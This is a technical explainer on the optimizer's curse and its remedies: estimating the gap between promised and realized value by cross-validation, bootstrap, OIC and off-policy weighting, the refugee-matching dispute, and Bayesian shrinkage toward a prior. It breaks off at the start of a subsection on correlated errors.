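# Correcting overoptimistic optimization with Bayesian shrinkage, robust optimization and conformal uncertainty sets

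## Why the option that looks best usually disappoints

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worth less than its estimate. It affects anyone who scores several options with an imperfect model and picks the top one, such as a firm choosing an investment or a health agency choosing a treatment after a trial. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, because picking the highest score favors options whose value happens to be overestimated. The winner's curse in auctions has a similar mathematical structure. The contractor who bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated its cost.

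Suppose a firm can fund only one of three projects. Its analysts estimate that project A is worth 10, project B 8 and project C 6. The standard errors (the typical size of the error in each estimate) are 4 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Under plain optimization, the firm compares the unadjusted estimates and funds the project with the highest one, so it picks A and budgets for it to be worth 10.

That 10 is A's *modeled value*, the value the model assigns to a decision before anyone carries it out. A's *realized value* is what the project is actually worth, averaged over everything the firm cannot control, so one unlucky year does not change it. The *gap* is the chosen decision's modeled value minus its realized value. *Regret* is the realized value of the best available decision minus that of the chosen one. If A's realized value is 7 and B's is 8, a firm that chooses A has a gap of 3 and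 a regret of 1.

### Why unbiased estimates do not help

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. For a project that the firm named in advance, an unbiased estimate gives an average gap of zero. Letting the estimates pick the project breaks this, and the proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, takes one line. Write $v_i$ for the realized value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

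$$V_c - v_c \;\ge\; V_c - v_b \;\ge\; V_b - v_b .$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second because no estimate is higher than $V_c$. Errors in the estimates don't affect which option is $b$, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the gap, is at least as large, so its average cannot be negative. The average is strictly positive whenever errors have some chance of lifting another option's estimate above that of $b$.

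In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the option that looks best falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. This gap grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

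Options of equal value are the hardest to tell apart, and the gap shrinks as the true values spread out. How fast it shrinks was a point on which the original paper went wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, replaced the figures for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ:

| Separation Δ | Average gap as published in 2006 | Corrected average gap | Chance of picking the best option |
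|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a separation of one standard deviation, the gap is 0.54, about two and a half times the published 0.22. A moderate difference between the options therefore still leaves a substantial gap, whereas the published figures implied that it nearly eliminated the problem.

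Errors shared by all the estimates do less harm. Suppose two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker picks an option with such an estimate. If the errors always move together, the chance is 50%, and the average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value is zero. In the firm's case, a mistaken forecast of market growth that raised all three estimates equally would not change how the projects rank.

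Averaging over many choices does not remove the overestimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a decision tree in which chance first settles which of many situations arises, and the decision maker then takes whichever of two options has the higher estimated value. In each situation, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, so the estimated value of the whole tree is too high as well.

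### An inflated forecast and a worse choice

The curse is easy to mistake for a proof that choosing the highest estimate is foolish. Gelman is explicit that it is no such thing: the trouble is the overoptimistic figure attached to the decision, and the decision itself may be fine. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how to evaluate the winning treatment in a randomized experiment, make the distinction exact with an identity:

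$$\underbrace{V_c - v_c}_{\text{gap}} \;=\; (V_c - v_b) \;+\; \underbrace{(v_b - v_c)}_{\text{regret}} .$$

The middle term is how much the winning estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option. When all three options are worthless, no choice is wrong, so regret is zero and the whole 0.85 is an inflated forecast. At a separation of 1.0, both terms contribute. The identity also explains the 2007 correction, which was attributed to an unspecified error in the simulation model. The published 0.22 is the average of the middle term alone and leaves out the average regret of 0.32.

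Subtracting the same amount from every estimate corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice. If the firm takes 3 off each project, the estimates become 7, 5 and 3. Its budget may now be realistic, but it still funds A. For some purposes that is enough. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of two treatments with equal noise, the recommended way to keep regret low when the treatments truly differed was to pick the one with the higher average. Corrections improved the forecast when the difference was small or absent. But removing the bias also makes an estimate more variable, sometimes so much that an experimenter can no longer tell whether a new design beats the existing one.

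When some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking itself becomes suspect. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a game with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, with almost no noise. On each of the other nine, the label is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest label among those nine was 60, and all nine boxes held 45 coins. A player who takes the box labeled 60 gets a gap of 15 between label and contents, and a regret of about 5 relative to the box labeled 50. Subtracting ten coins from every label would not change the player's choice.

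Suppose that, of the three projects, A and B are both really worth 8, the errors in their estimates are independent and normal, and C has no chance of being chosen. A's estimate is then the higher one half the time. When it is, it is too high by 3.1 on average, compared with only 0.2 for B's estimate when that is higher. A sensible correction would therefore reduce A's estimate much more than B's, and if the difference between the reductions were more than 2, the firm would switch to B. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that makes unequal adjustments of this kind.

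### Noise, misspecification and distribution shift

So far the errors have all been *noise*, which comes from having a limited sample and averages out with more data. The standard errors of 4, 1 and 0.5 measure only this noise, but a model can also be wrong in ways that no standard error reflects.

*Misspecification* means that the model family cannot represent the true process, even with unlimited data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A decision maker sets a dose between 0 and 1. The true value rises linearly from zero to a peak at some dose, then falls linearly back to zero at dose 1. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data on doses spread evenly over the range, but fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at a dose of 0.99 and has a height of 100, the fitted line has a root-mean-square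 error under 6, which is very good by the usual standard. But the line is highest at dose 1, where the modeled value is 99.5 and the realized value is zero.

Holding back part of the data to check the value would not have exposed this, because fitting a straight line to the held-back part would give the same line. Bastani and colleagues also build an example in which the model family does contain the truth, and the bias comes from regularization, the damping that stops a flexible model from fitting noise. In both examples, the error occurs where historical data are sparse, so it barely affects measured accuracy, but the optimizer selects an option from that region.

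*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which the decision is used, such as a new region, another season or a changed market. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, illustrate it with a retailer who must order stock before knowing demand. If a missed sale costs three times as much as an unsold unit, the best order is the 75th percentile of demand on the days the stock will be sold. A retailer who takes the percentile from last year's sales will order too little if demand has risen and too much if it has fallen. When the whole distribution moves up or down by a fixed amount, the retailer loses more to missed sales and leftovers than the model predicted, whichever way it moved. Distribution shift doesn't always make results worse than estimated, though, because a boom can lift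 every project above its estimate.

The three sources can overlap. In the dosing example, the historical doses covered the whole range but the optimized policy uses only dose 1, so optimizing has itself shifted the distribution on which the model needs to be accurate. This is a reason to be wary of any correction based only on the standard errors.

### Retraining the predictor or correcting the decision

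Most applied work uses *predict-then-optimize*, which fits a predictor for accuracy and then optimizes as if its predictions were true. The main alternative is *decision-focused training*, which fits the predictor to reduce the regret of the decisions it leads to. Liu (2026) motivates this method in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* with a choice between two routes. One has a fixed cost of 1, and the other has a cost that varies with a condition $x$, such as the weather. The choice depends only on whether the second cost is above or below 1, and the true cost crosses 1 near $x = 1$. The best-fitting straight line puts the crossing at $x = 4$, while a line that fits the data much worse puts it in the right place and gives nearly optimal decisions.

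Whether the retraining helps depends largely on whether the model is misspecified. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that when the model family contains the true model and data are plentiful, fitting first and optimizing afterwards gives lower regret than training for the decision. This holds for the whole distribution of regret as well as its mean, and the order reverses when the family is wrong. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, tested a misspecified model on a grid of roads, using a linear predictor for costs that followed an eighth-degree polynomial. Training for accuracy left a regret of 15.4% of the best route's cost, and their decision-focused method reduced it to 4.2%.

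That is a large gain, and someone who controls the predictor and has a single fixed problem, but whose model may be wrong, should probably take it. There are still good reasons to want a correction that leaves the predictor unchanged.

One forecast often serves many decisions, and a predictor trained for one decision can do poorly on another. When Lee and colleagues reused their trained predictors to find a route between the other two corners of the grid, the accuracy-trained one had a regret of 14%. The decision-focused ones ranged from 21% to 123%, with the widely used SPO+ method at 43%. But on a budget-allocation problem with a tightened budget, their decision-focused predictor kept its lead, with a regret of 1.6% against 4.3%. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) describes a middle course, in which a single forecaster passes a separate calibration test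 for each decision it will serve. Every user can then safely act on the forecast as it stands, but the decisions must be known beforehand.

The decision maker may also have no access to the predictor's internals. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) starts from a situation common in operations, where a black-box forecasting model feeds an optimization model but provides no usable description of its own errors. Retraining the forecaster is then impossible or is another department's responsibility.

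Training for low regret does not by itself produce reliable value estimates. Regret depends only on which option the decision maker chooses, so a predictor can rank the projects perfectly and still value A at 10 when it is worth 7. A firm that has to borrow against the project needs a value it can defend. A later correction can add a guarantee to any black-box predictor. For example, *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) gives a bound on the regret of the uncorrected decision that holds for a finite sample, at a reliability the user chooses. The bound requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and distribution shift can break that condition.

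## Measuring the gap between promised and realized value

A firm that funds project A on an estimated value of 10 will learn the gap between promised and realized value once the project has run. To correct for the gap in advance, the firm must estimate it from existing data. This is easier when the data also show what other decisions would have achieved. For example, a retailer with a record of daily demand can calculate what any order size would have earned on each past day. But a resettlement agency that sends a refugee to one city never learns whether the same person would have found work in another.

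### Held-out data, cross-validation and the bootstrap

The simplest method is to choose using one part of the data and estimate the chosen option's value using the rest. Suppose each of the firm's three estimates is an average of many pilot results. The firm can choose a project using half of each project's results, then average the chosen project's remaining results. Those held-out results had no influence on the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the project's value. Subtracting it from the first-half estimate gives an unbiased estimate of the gap. Both the choice and the valuation rely on less precise estimates, because halving the number of results raises A's standard error from 4 to about 5.7.

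Cross-validation wastes less data than a single holdout set. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into K equal parts, chooses a decision using all but one of them, estimates its value on the part left out, and averages the estimates over the K rounds. Each round's decision is based on less data than the one the analyst will carry out, so it is usually a little worse, and the estimated value comes out too low. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, show that for a fixed K the shortfall is about $B/((K-1)n)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $B$ depends on the problem. Leaving out one observation at a time makes the shortfall negligible but requires solving $n$ optimization problems.

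To estimate the gap with the bootstrap, the analyst draws $n$ observations with replacement from the original data and finds the best decision for that sample. The analyst then subtracts the decision's value in the original data from its value in the sample. The average difference over many samples is an estimate of the gap.

Resampling the data can only reuse observed outcomes. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, study an insurer whose measure of risk gives exponentially more weight to larger losses. If the insurer is very risk-averse, the risk estimated from 500 observed losses is still clearly too low, and so is the premium. A bootstrap correction doesn't fully correct this, because a catastrophe missing from the sample is also missing from every resample. Cross-validation can inherit the error for the same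 reason. Sadana and colleagues get better results by first fitting a distribution with a component devoted to extreme losses, then resampling from it.

### A formula in place of repeated optimization

Iyengar and colleagues replace the repeated optimization with a formula. Their Optimizer's Information Criterion (OIC) approximates the average gap, and the error of the approximation shrinks faster than $1/n$. Write $v(d;\xi)$ for the value of decision $d$ when the outcome is $\xi$, and $\hat d$ for the decision with the highest average value over the $n$ observed outcomes. Choosing $\hat d$ is *sample average optimization*. If the decision is a single number with no binding limits, the corrected estimate, restated here from costs to values, is

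$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(\hat d;\xi_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{S}{C}.$$

Here $S$ is the average squared slope of $v$ at $\hat d$, and $C$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the average value falls on either side of its peak.

Each observation pulls the decision toward whatever would have been best for that observation, and the analyst then uses the same observation to value the decision. The slope measures the strength of the pull. A given pull moves the decision further when the peak is flat. With several decision variables, $S$ and $C$ become matrices and the ratio becomes the trace of $C^{-1}S$. A more general version covers decisions reached in other ways, including predict-then-optimize. It multiplies how far each observation moves the fitted parameters by how much that movement raises the value at the same observation. The Akaike information criterion is a special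 case in which the value is the log-likelihood of a correct model and the correction is the number of parameters divided by $n$.

For a retailer who buys at $c$ and sells at $p$, the ratio $S/C$ equals $c(p-c)/(p f)$, where $f$ is the probability density of demand at the chosen order size. If the cost is 2, the price is 5 and demand is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100, the best order is about 92 units, with an expected profit of about 117 a day. The formula then gives a gap of $300/n$ for $n$ days of data. With 50 days, the modeled profit is therefore too high by about 6 a day on average. The standard error of a 50-day average profit is about 23, nearly four times as large. OIC removes the systematic error but not the noise, and Iyengar and colleagues state that it does not improve the mean squared error of the estimate.

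OIC can be much faster than cross-validation. Iyengar and colleagues tested both on a portfolio of ten assets with 50 observations. Under sample average optimization, the true gap was 0.091, and OIC's estimate was off by 0.005, compared with 0.025 for five-fold cross-validation. When they chose the portfolio with a slower robust method, OIC took under 0.002 seconds, while five-fold cross-validation took about three seconds and ten-fold took almost seven. For a neural network that predicted wine quality, OIC took about 3 minutes and five-fold cross-validation about 14.

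OIC requires a smooth peak, so it doesn't apply to a choice among three separate projects. Linear problems need smoothing first because their best solutions sit at corners. OIC also becomes unreliable when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. On the same wine data, Iyengar and colleagues fitted a quadratic model with 92 parameters to 650 wines. The uncorrected average overstated the model's realized value by 0.38, OIC overstated it by 0.21, and five-fold cross-validation understated it by 0.22.

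A variant of OIC helps detect misspecification. The analyst estimates the decision's value under a fitted model, such as an exponential distribution of demand, and corrects for estimation noise. The analyst then estimates the same decision's value with ordinary OIC, which uses the observed outcomes. If the two estimates differ a lot, the model family is wrong in a way that matters for this decision, even if it fits the data well by the usual measures.

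### Valuing decisions that nobody tried

The resettlement agency cannot use any of these methods directly, because its records contain each person's outcome in one location only. Let $x_i$ be the characteristics of person $i$, $t_i$ the location where the agency placed that person, and $y_i$ the outcome, equal to 1 for someone who found work and 0 otherwise. A new policy $\pi$ would send the person to $\pi(x_i)$. *Model-based evaluation* fits a model $\hat Q(x,t)$ that predicts the outcome of any person in any location, and averages its predictions for the policy's choices over $N$ people:

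$$\hat V_{\text{MB}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Q\big(x_i,\pi(x_i)\big).$$

The bias of model-based evaluation is the average prediction error over the pairs of people and locations that the policy selects. The evaluation is valid if the predictions are unbiased for every pair and the analyst chose the policy without using the evaluation model or its data. Unbiasedness for every pair is a very strong condition, and good accuracy on past placements does not establish it, because the new policy may select pairs that were rare in the past.

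*Inverse probability weighting* uses no predictions. It counts only the people whom the agency happened to send where the new policy would have sent them, and divides each one's outcome by the probability $p(t_i\mid x_i)$ of that placement:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf 1\{t_i=\pi(x_i)\}\,y_i}{p(t_i\mid x_i)}.$$

If a location received one refugee in ten at random, each match there counts for ten people. The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows the probabilities, every choice the policy makes had some chance of occurring, and the analyst chose the policy using other data. One person's placement must also not affect another's outcome. An analyst who estimates the probabilities from records must assume in addition that no unrecorded factor influenced both placement and employment.

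The weakness of this estimate is its high variance. Suppose an agency had assigned 1,000 refugees evenly and at random to 43 locations. Only about 23 of them would have gone to the location a given policy would choose, and each of these matches would count for 43 people. If 34% of refugees find work, the estimated employment rate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Small locations increase the variance further, because a single match there carries an even larger weight.

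*Augmented inverse probability weighting* (AIPW) combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's predictions and uses the matched people to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{AIPW}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat Q\big(x_i,\pi(x_i)\big)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{t_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{p(t_i\mid x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat Q(x_i,t_i)\big)\right].$$

If the probabilities are known and the data are fresh, this estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model is. A good model reduces the variance because it leaves smaller errors to correct, but a poor one can increase it.

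### Accurate models with large gaps

To find out how often researchers rely on model-based evaluation, Bastani and colleagues searched *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that fit a model to data, optimize a decision with it and report an estimated improvement as a main result. A keyword search returned 875 papers, a language model narrowed these to 111, and the team read all 111 and kept 55. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those 53 estimated the policy's value with the same model used to choose it.

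Many of the papers offered no justification. Of those that gave one, 25 cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited the stability of its results, for example across subsamples. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. The survey covered only papers in one journal that reported an improvement, so the share in other fields may differ.

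A model can have low average error and still greatly overstate the value of the decision it selects. In the earlier dosing example, a line that fitted almost perfectly predicted the highest value at a dose whose true value was zero. If the true peak has height $h$ and lies a distance $\epsilon$ below the maximum dose, the line's mean squared error is at most $\epsilon h^2/3$, for any $\epsilon$ up to one half, and the gap is $(1-\epsilon/2)h$. Moving the peak closer to the maximum dose therefore both improves the fit and widens the gap. With a peak of 100 at a dose of 0.99, every observed value at doses above 0.999 is below 10, while the line predicts more than 99, but only one observation in a thousand lies in that range. An evaluation that relied on observations near the chosen dose, as inverse probability weighting does, would expose the error.

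A richer model family would avoid that particular mistake. Bastani and colleagues' second example shows that a correct family is not enough either. An agency can send refugees to a large city ($t=1$) or a small one ($t=0$). Each person has one characteristic $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the true outcome is $bx$ in both cities, plus noise. Where people go makes no difference. The analyst fits

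$$\beta_1 t+\beta_2 x+\beta_3\,tx,$$

which contains the truth, with $\beta_2=b$ and the other coefficients zero. The method is ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients in order to keep the estimates stable.

In the past, nearly everyone went to the large city, so $x$ and $tx$ are nearly equal for almost every person. The data determine the sum $\beta_2+\beta_3$ well but provide little information about how to divide it. The penalty is smallest when the two are equal, so ridge regression sets both close to $b/2$. The model then correctly predicts $bx$ for the large city but predicts $bx/2$ for the small city. The small city therefore looks better for anyone with a negative $x$, and the policy sends them all there. The modeled average outcome is $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.2b$, but the realized average is zero, as it would be under any policy.

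Sample splitting does not help here. Suppose the analyst uses four separate samples: one to fit the model that guides the policy, one to optimize, one to fit a second model for evaluation and one to evaluate. The second model has the same penalty and its data have the same lack of variation, so it also halves $b$ and reproduces the $0.2b$. Splitting removes errors that vary from sample to sample, but this error is nearly identical in all of them. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the model can become almost perfectly accurate and stable while the gap stays above a fixed fraction of $b$.

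The proof depends on the small city's share of refugees shrinking as the sample grows. If the share stayed fixed and the analyst relaxed the penalty as data accumulated, the gap would eventually disappear. The danger is therefore greatest for options that remain rare in the data, and large organizations with many options usually have many rare ones.

### The refugee-matching dispute

In 2018 Kirk Bansak and others proposed using predicted employment to decide where to send refugees, and a team led by Narges Ahani developed a similar system in 2021. In model-based evaluations, they estimated employment gains of between 22% and 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated the American setting of the 2018 study, but made any gain impossible. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, and every location was filled to capacity, so reassigning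 people changed who was likely to find work but not the expected total.

In each run, the researchers trained a model on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimized the assignment of another 1,000 across 43 locations. They evaluated 250 assignments for each kind of model. With gradient-boosted trees, the method used in the 2018 study, model-based evaluation estimated a gain of about 60%. The other two models, a penalized logistic regression and a random forest designed to reduce bias, had smaller gaps between promised and realized value, but the ranking changed under other simulation settings.

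Ahani's team had supported its estimate by refitting the model on bootstrap samples and using the refitted models to value the same assignment again. In the simulation, this method left the logistic regression's gap at least as large as before. The boosted trees' gap shrank but remained large. Most of the forest's gap disappeared, though the forest did badly in other versions of the simulation. Inverse probability weighting was unbiased throughout, but its estimates varied too much to be useful.

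The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can report a large gain where none exists. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether the gains in the original studies were real. They sent their critique to both teams before publishing it, and Bansak's team responded by re-evaluating its assignments with real outcomes. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used records from an American agency that they say had placed these refugees without regard to expected employment. They estimated the value of the original 2018 assignments and of new assignments for 2016 arrivals based on a different model. In the comparison below, each location's placement probability is its share of past arrivals.

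| Method | Gain, original assignments (95% interval) | Gain, new assignments (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

The employment rate under the agency's own placements was about 34% in both cases. Bansak and colleagues ran ten such comparisons, varying the data, how they estimated the probabilities, how they treated small locations, and whether the algorithm placed families as they arrived or all at once. Every estimated gain was positive. The inverse probability weighting estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 percentage points, and four of the ten intervals included zero. The model-based estimates were not consistently the highest.

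Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the curse because their predictions were conservative. Boosted trees are built in small, damped steps, which can lower high predictions, and the newer model was Bayesian and pulled estimates toward the average. If a model captures enough of the differences between locations to find a good assignment but underestimates their size, the realized value can even exceed the modeled one.

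This is good evidence that the gains were at least partly real, and Bastani and colleagues say the new estimates establish them. The size of the gains is much less certain. The ten comparisons reuse the same two groups of refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations would be. With an interval from −4.5 to 23.6, the model-based figure of 13.2 could also be several points too high. And the team could learn that its model had been cautious enough only by checking observed outcomes, because the model-based figures in the simulation looked just as convincing.

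### Which estimate to use

Bastani and colleagues call the most dangerous situation "medium data", where there are enough observations to fit a model that passes the usual checks but too few for inverse probability weighting to contradict it. Their simulation, with about 30,000 observations and 43 locations, is an example. The first thing to check is therefore how many past cases match the decisions under consideration, since the total number of observations is a poor guide to this.

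| What the data contain | Estimate to use | Signs that it is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The value of any decision can be computed, and optimizing is quick | Leave-one-out or ten-fold cross-validation | Results vary widely between folds, or the value depends on rare events missing from the sample |
| The value of any decision can be computed and changes smoothly, but optimizing is slow | OIC | The model has many parameters for its data, or a small change in the data makes a limit on the decision start or stop binding |
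| Outcomes only for decisions taken, known random assignment, many matches | Inverse probability weighting or AIPW, on data that played no part in choosing the policy | A few heavily weighted cases supply most of the estimate |
| The same, but few matches | AIPW with its interval, after merging rare options or simplifying the policy | The interval includes zero while the model-based estimate looks precise |
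| Past decisions followed unrecorded reasons, or the proposed one has never occurred | A new randomized trial, with the model-based figure as a hypothesis to test | Most of the modeled gain comes from options that were rare in the past |

None of these estimates accounts for distribution shift. If conditions have changed since last year, a held-out sample from last year's data is as unrepresentative as the rest.

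An organization that expects to need such estimates can prepare by making its current decisions partly at random, with known probabilities, so that its records continue to include alternatives. This may do little harm. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* reports that randomizing which reviewers received which papers reduced review quality only marginally.

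## Shrinking the estimates toward a prior

Cross-validation and similar methods estimate the gap for a decision that the analyst has already chosen. Smith and Winkler's remedy in *The optimizer's curse*, which they call "disciplined skepticism", adjusts every option's estimate before the comparison, which can change which option wins. Before seeing the estimates, the analyst writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for what an option is worth. The analyst also states how noisy each estimate is. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the estimate into a *posterior* distribution, and the decision maker picks the option with the highest posterior mean. The noisier an estimate is, the further it moves toward the prior mean, a movement statisticians call *shrinkage*.

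### The normal case

Suppose that the prior for the realized value $v_i$ of option $i$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and that the estimate $V_i$ equals $v_i$ plus an independent normal error with variance $e_i^2$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of $v_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v_i-m)^2}{2s^2}-\frac{(V_i-v_i)^2}{2e_i^2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $v_i$, so the posterior is also normal and its mean $\hat v_i$ lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\hat v_i-m)/s^2=(V_i-\hat v_i)/e_i^2$, and therefore

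$$\hat v_i = m + w_i\,(V_i-m),\qquad w_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e_i^2}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains after shrinkage. It is 1 for an exact estimate and 1/2 when the noise is as large as the spread of true values.

Suppose the firm believes that projects like its three candidates are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The table also shows the results for a prior mean of 9.

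| Project | Estimate | Standard error | Weight | Posterior mean (prior mean 5) | Posterior mean (prior mean 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 5.94 | 6.18 |

With a prior mean of 5, shrinkage removes four fifths of project A's estimated lead over a typical project, and the firm funds B. Under this model, there is still about a 24% chance that A is worth more than B. With a prior mean of 9, A's estimate is already close to the mean, so it hardly moves. B's estimate is below the mean and precise enough that shrinkage raises it only a little, so the firm funds A.

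If all three standard errors had been equal, every project would have had the same weight. The posterior means would have been closer together than the estimates but in the same order, so the firm would have had a better forecast but made the same choice. Shrinkage can reorder the options only if the errors are unequal or different kinds of project have different priors. Shrinkage with equal weights can still change a decision that depends on a threshold. A firm that funds every project worth more than some minimum will fund fewer once the high estimates come down.

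### Why the average gap disappears

Let $D$ stand for all the estimates together, and let $c$ be the option with the highest posterior mean. Once $D$ is known, $c$ is known too, so

$$E[\hat v_c - v_c \mid D] = \hat v_c - E[v_c\mid D] = \hat v_c-\hat v_c = 0 .$$

The expected gap is zero for every possible set of estimates, so it is also zero on average. This holds whenever the prior and the error model match reality, even if the distributions aren't normal, the errors are correlated or the estimates are biased. Under the same conditions, no other way of using these estimates to choose gives a higher expected realized value.

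It also applies to a portfolio, because the posterior mean of a sum is the sum of the posterior means. If the firm can fund two projects and the prior mean is 5, it picks A and B with or without shrinkage. But with shrinkage it expects a total value of 13.4, compared with 18 from the unadjusted estimates.

This is consistent with the proof that picking the highest of several unbiased estimates produces a gap, because the two results average over different things. An unbiased estimate is right on average over the errors for a fixed true value, whereas a posterior mean is right on average over the true values for fixed estimates. Smith and Winkler regard this as a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, because the decision maker knows the estimates and not the true values at the time of the decision. However, posterior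 means are biased for any particular option. A truly exceptional project will look less exceptional after shrinkage, even if the firm repeats the analysis many times with fresh data of the same quality.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) draws a practical rule from this distinction. The paper considers a company that tests changes to its product on random groups of users and launches the successful changes. If each experiment tests a different change, and the effects of those changes follow the prior, the posterior needs no further correction for launching only the winners. If the company instead tests one change many times and estimates its effect from only the tests it passed, the true effect is the same in every test, and the analyst must model the selection explicitly.

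### Estimating the prior from comparable options

When there are many similar options, the prior can be estimated from their data. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by their reviews. The site scored each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site-wide average, which was then 3.66, so three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

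Karnofsky notes that the site didn't justify choosing ten and that it was unclear what a justification would look like. Under the normal model, if reviews of the same beer have variance $\sigma^2$ and quality among beers has variance $s^2$, the average of $n$ reviews has error variance $\sigma^2/n$ and gets weight $n/(n+\sigma^2/s^2)$. Ten is therefore the right number if the variance among reviews of one beer is ten times the variance in quality among beers. A site with millions of reviews can estimate both variances.

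Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes*. The average of the estimates serves as the prior mean. The variance of the estimates across options is roughly $s^2$ plus the average error variance, so subtracting the average error variance gives an estimate of $s^2$. The method needs a fair number of options, and the firm's three projects are too few to estimate how much projects differ. Their estimates have a variance of 4 but an average error variance of 5.75, so the subtraction gives a negative number.

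The *James–Stein estimator*, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, shows that shrinkage can help even if no prior is true. For $n$ options with independent normal errors of equal variance $e^2$, a version that shrinks toward the group average $\bar V$ is

$$\hat v_i=\bar V+\left(1-\frac{(n-3)\,e^2}{\sum_j (V_j-\bar V)^2}\right)(V_i-\bar V).$$

With four or more options, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the unadjusted estimates, whatever the true values are. In practice, analysts replace a negative factor in the large brackets with zero. If ten options have equal true values, the highest unadjusted estimate is too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, and this correction reduces the gap to about 0.39. The guarantee applies only to the total error, so the estimate for an unusual option may get worse. Because this version assumes equal error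 variances, it improves the forecast without changing which option comes first.

A *hierarchical model* treats the prior's mean and spread as uncertain. Smith and Winkler suggest one that shrinks each estimate toward a weighted combination of the analyst's initial prior mean and the average of the current estimates, with more weight on the average when there are more options.

Records of past decisions can also supply the prior, but they usually include realized values only for the chosen options. In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) simulated 100 decisions in which the true values had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary regression on the chosen options estimated the mean as 4.01 and the standard deviation as 0.61. It also attributed the whole gap between estimates and realized values to forecasters' general optimism, which caused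 only 44% of it. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö then added the estimates of the rejected options and used an algorithm that alternates between filling in the missing outcomes and refitting the distributions. The estimated mean was then 3.00 and the standard deviation 0.99. A firm that wants to learn its own prior should therefore keep the estimates for projects it rejected.

### What correlation changes

When errors or true values are correlated, each option's posterior mean depends on all the estimates. With $S$ for the covariance matrix of the true values and $E$ for that of the errors, the formula becomes

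$$\hat v = m + S\,(S+E)^{-1}(V-m).$$

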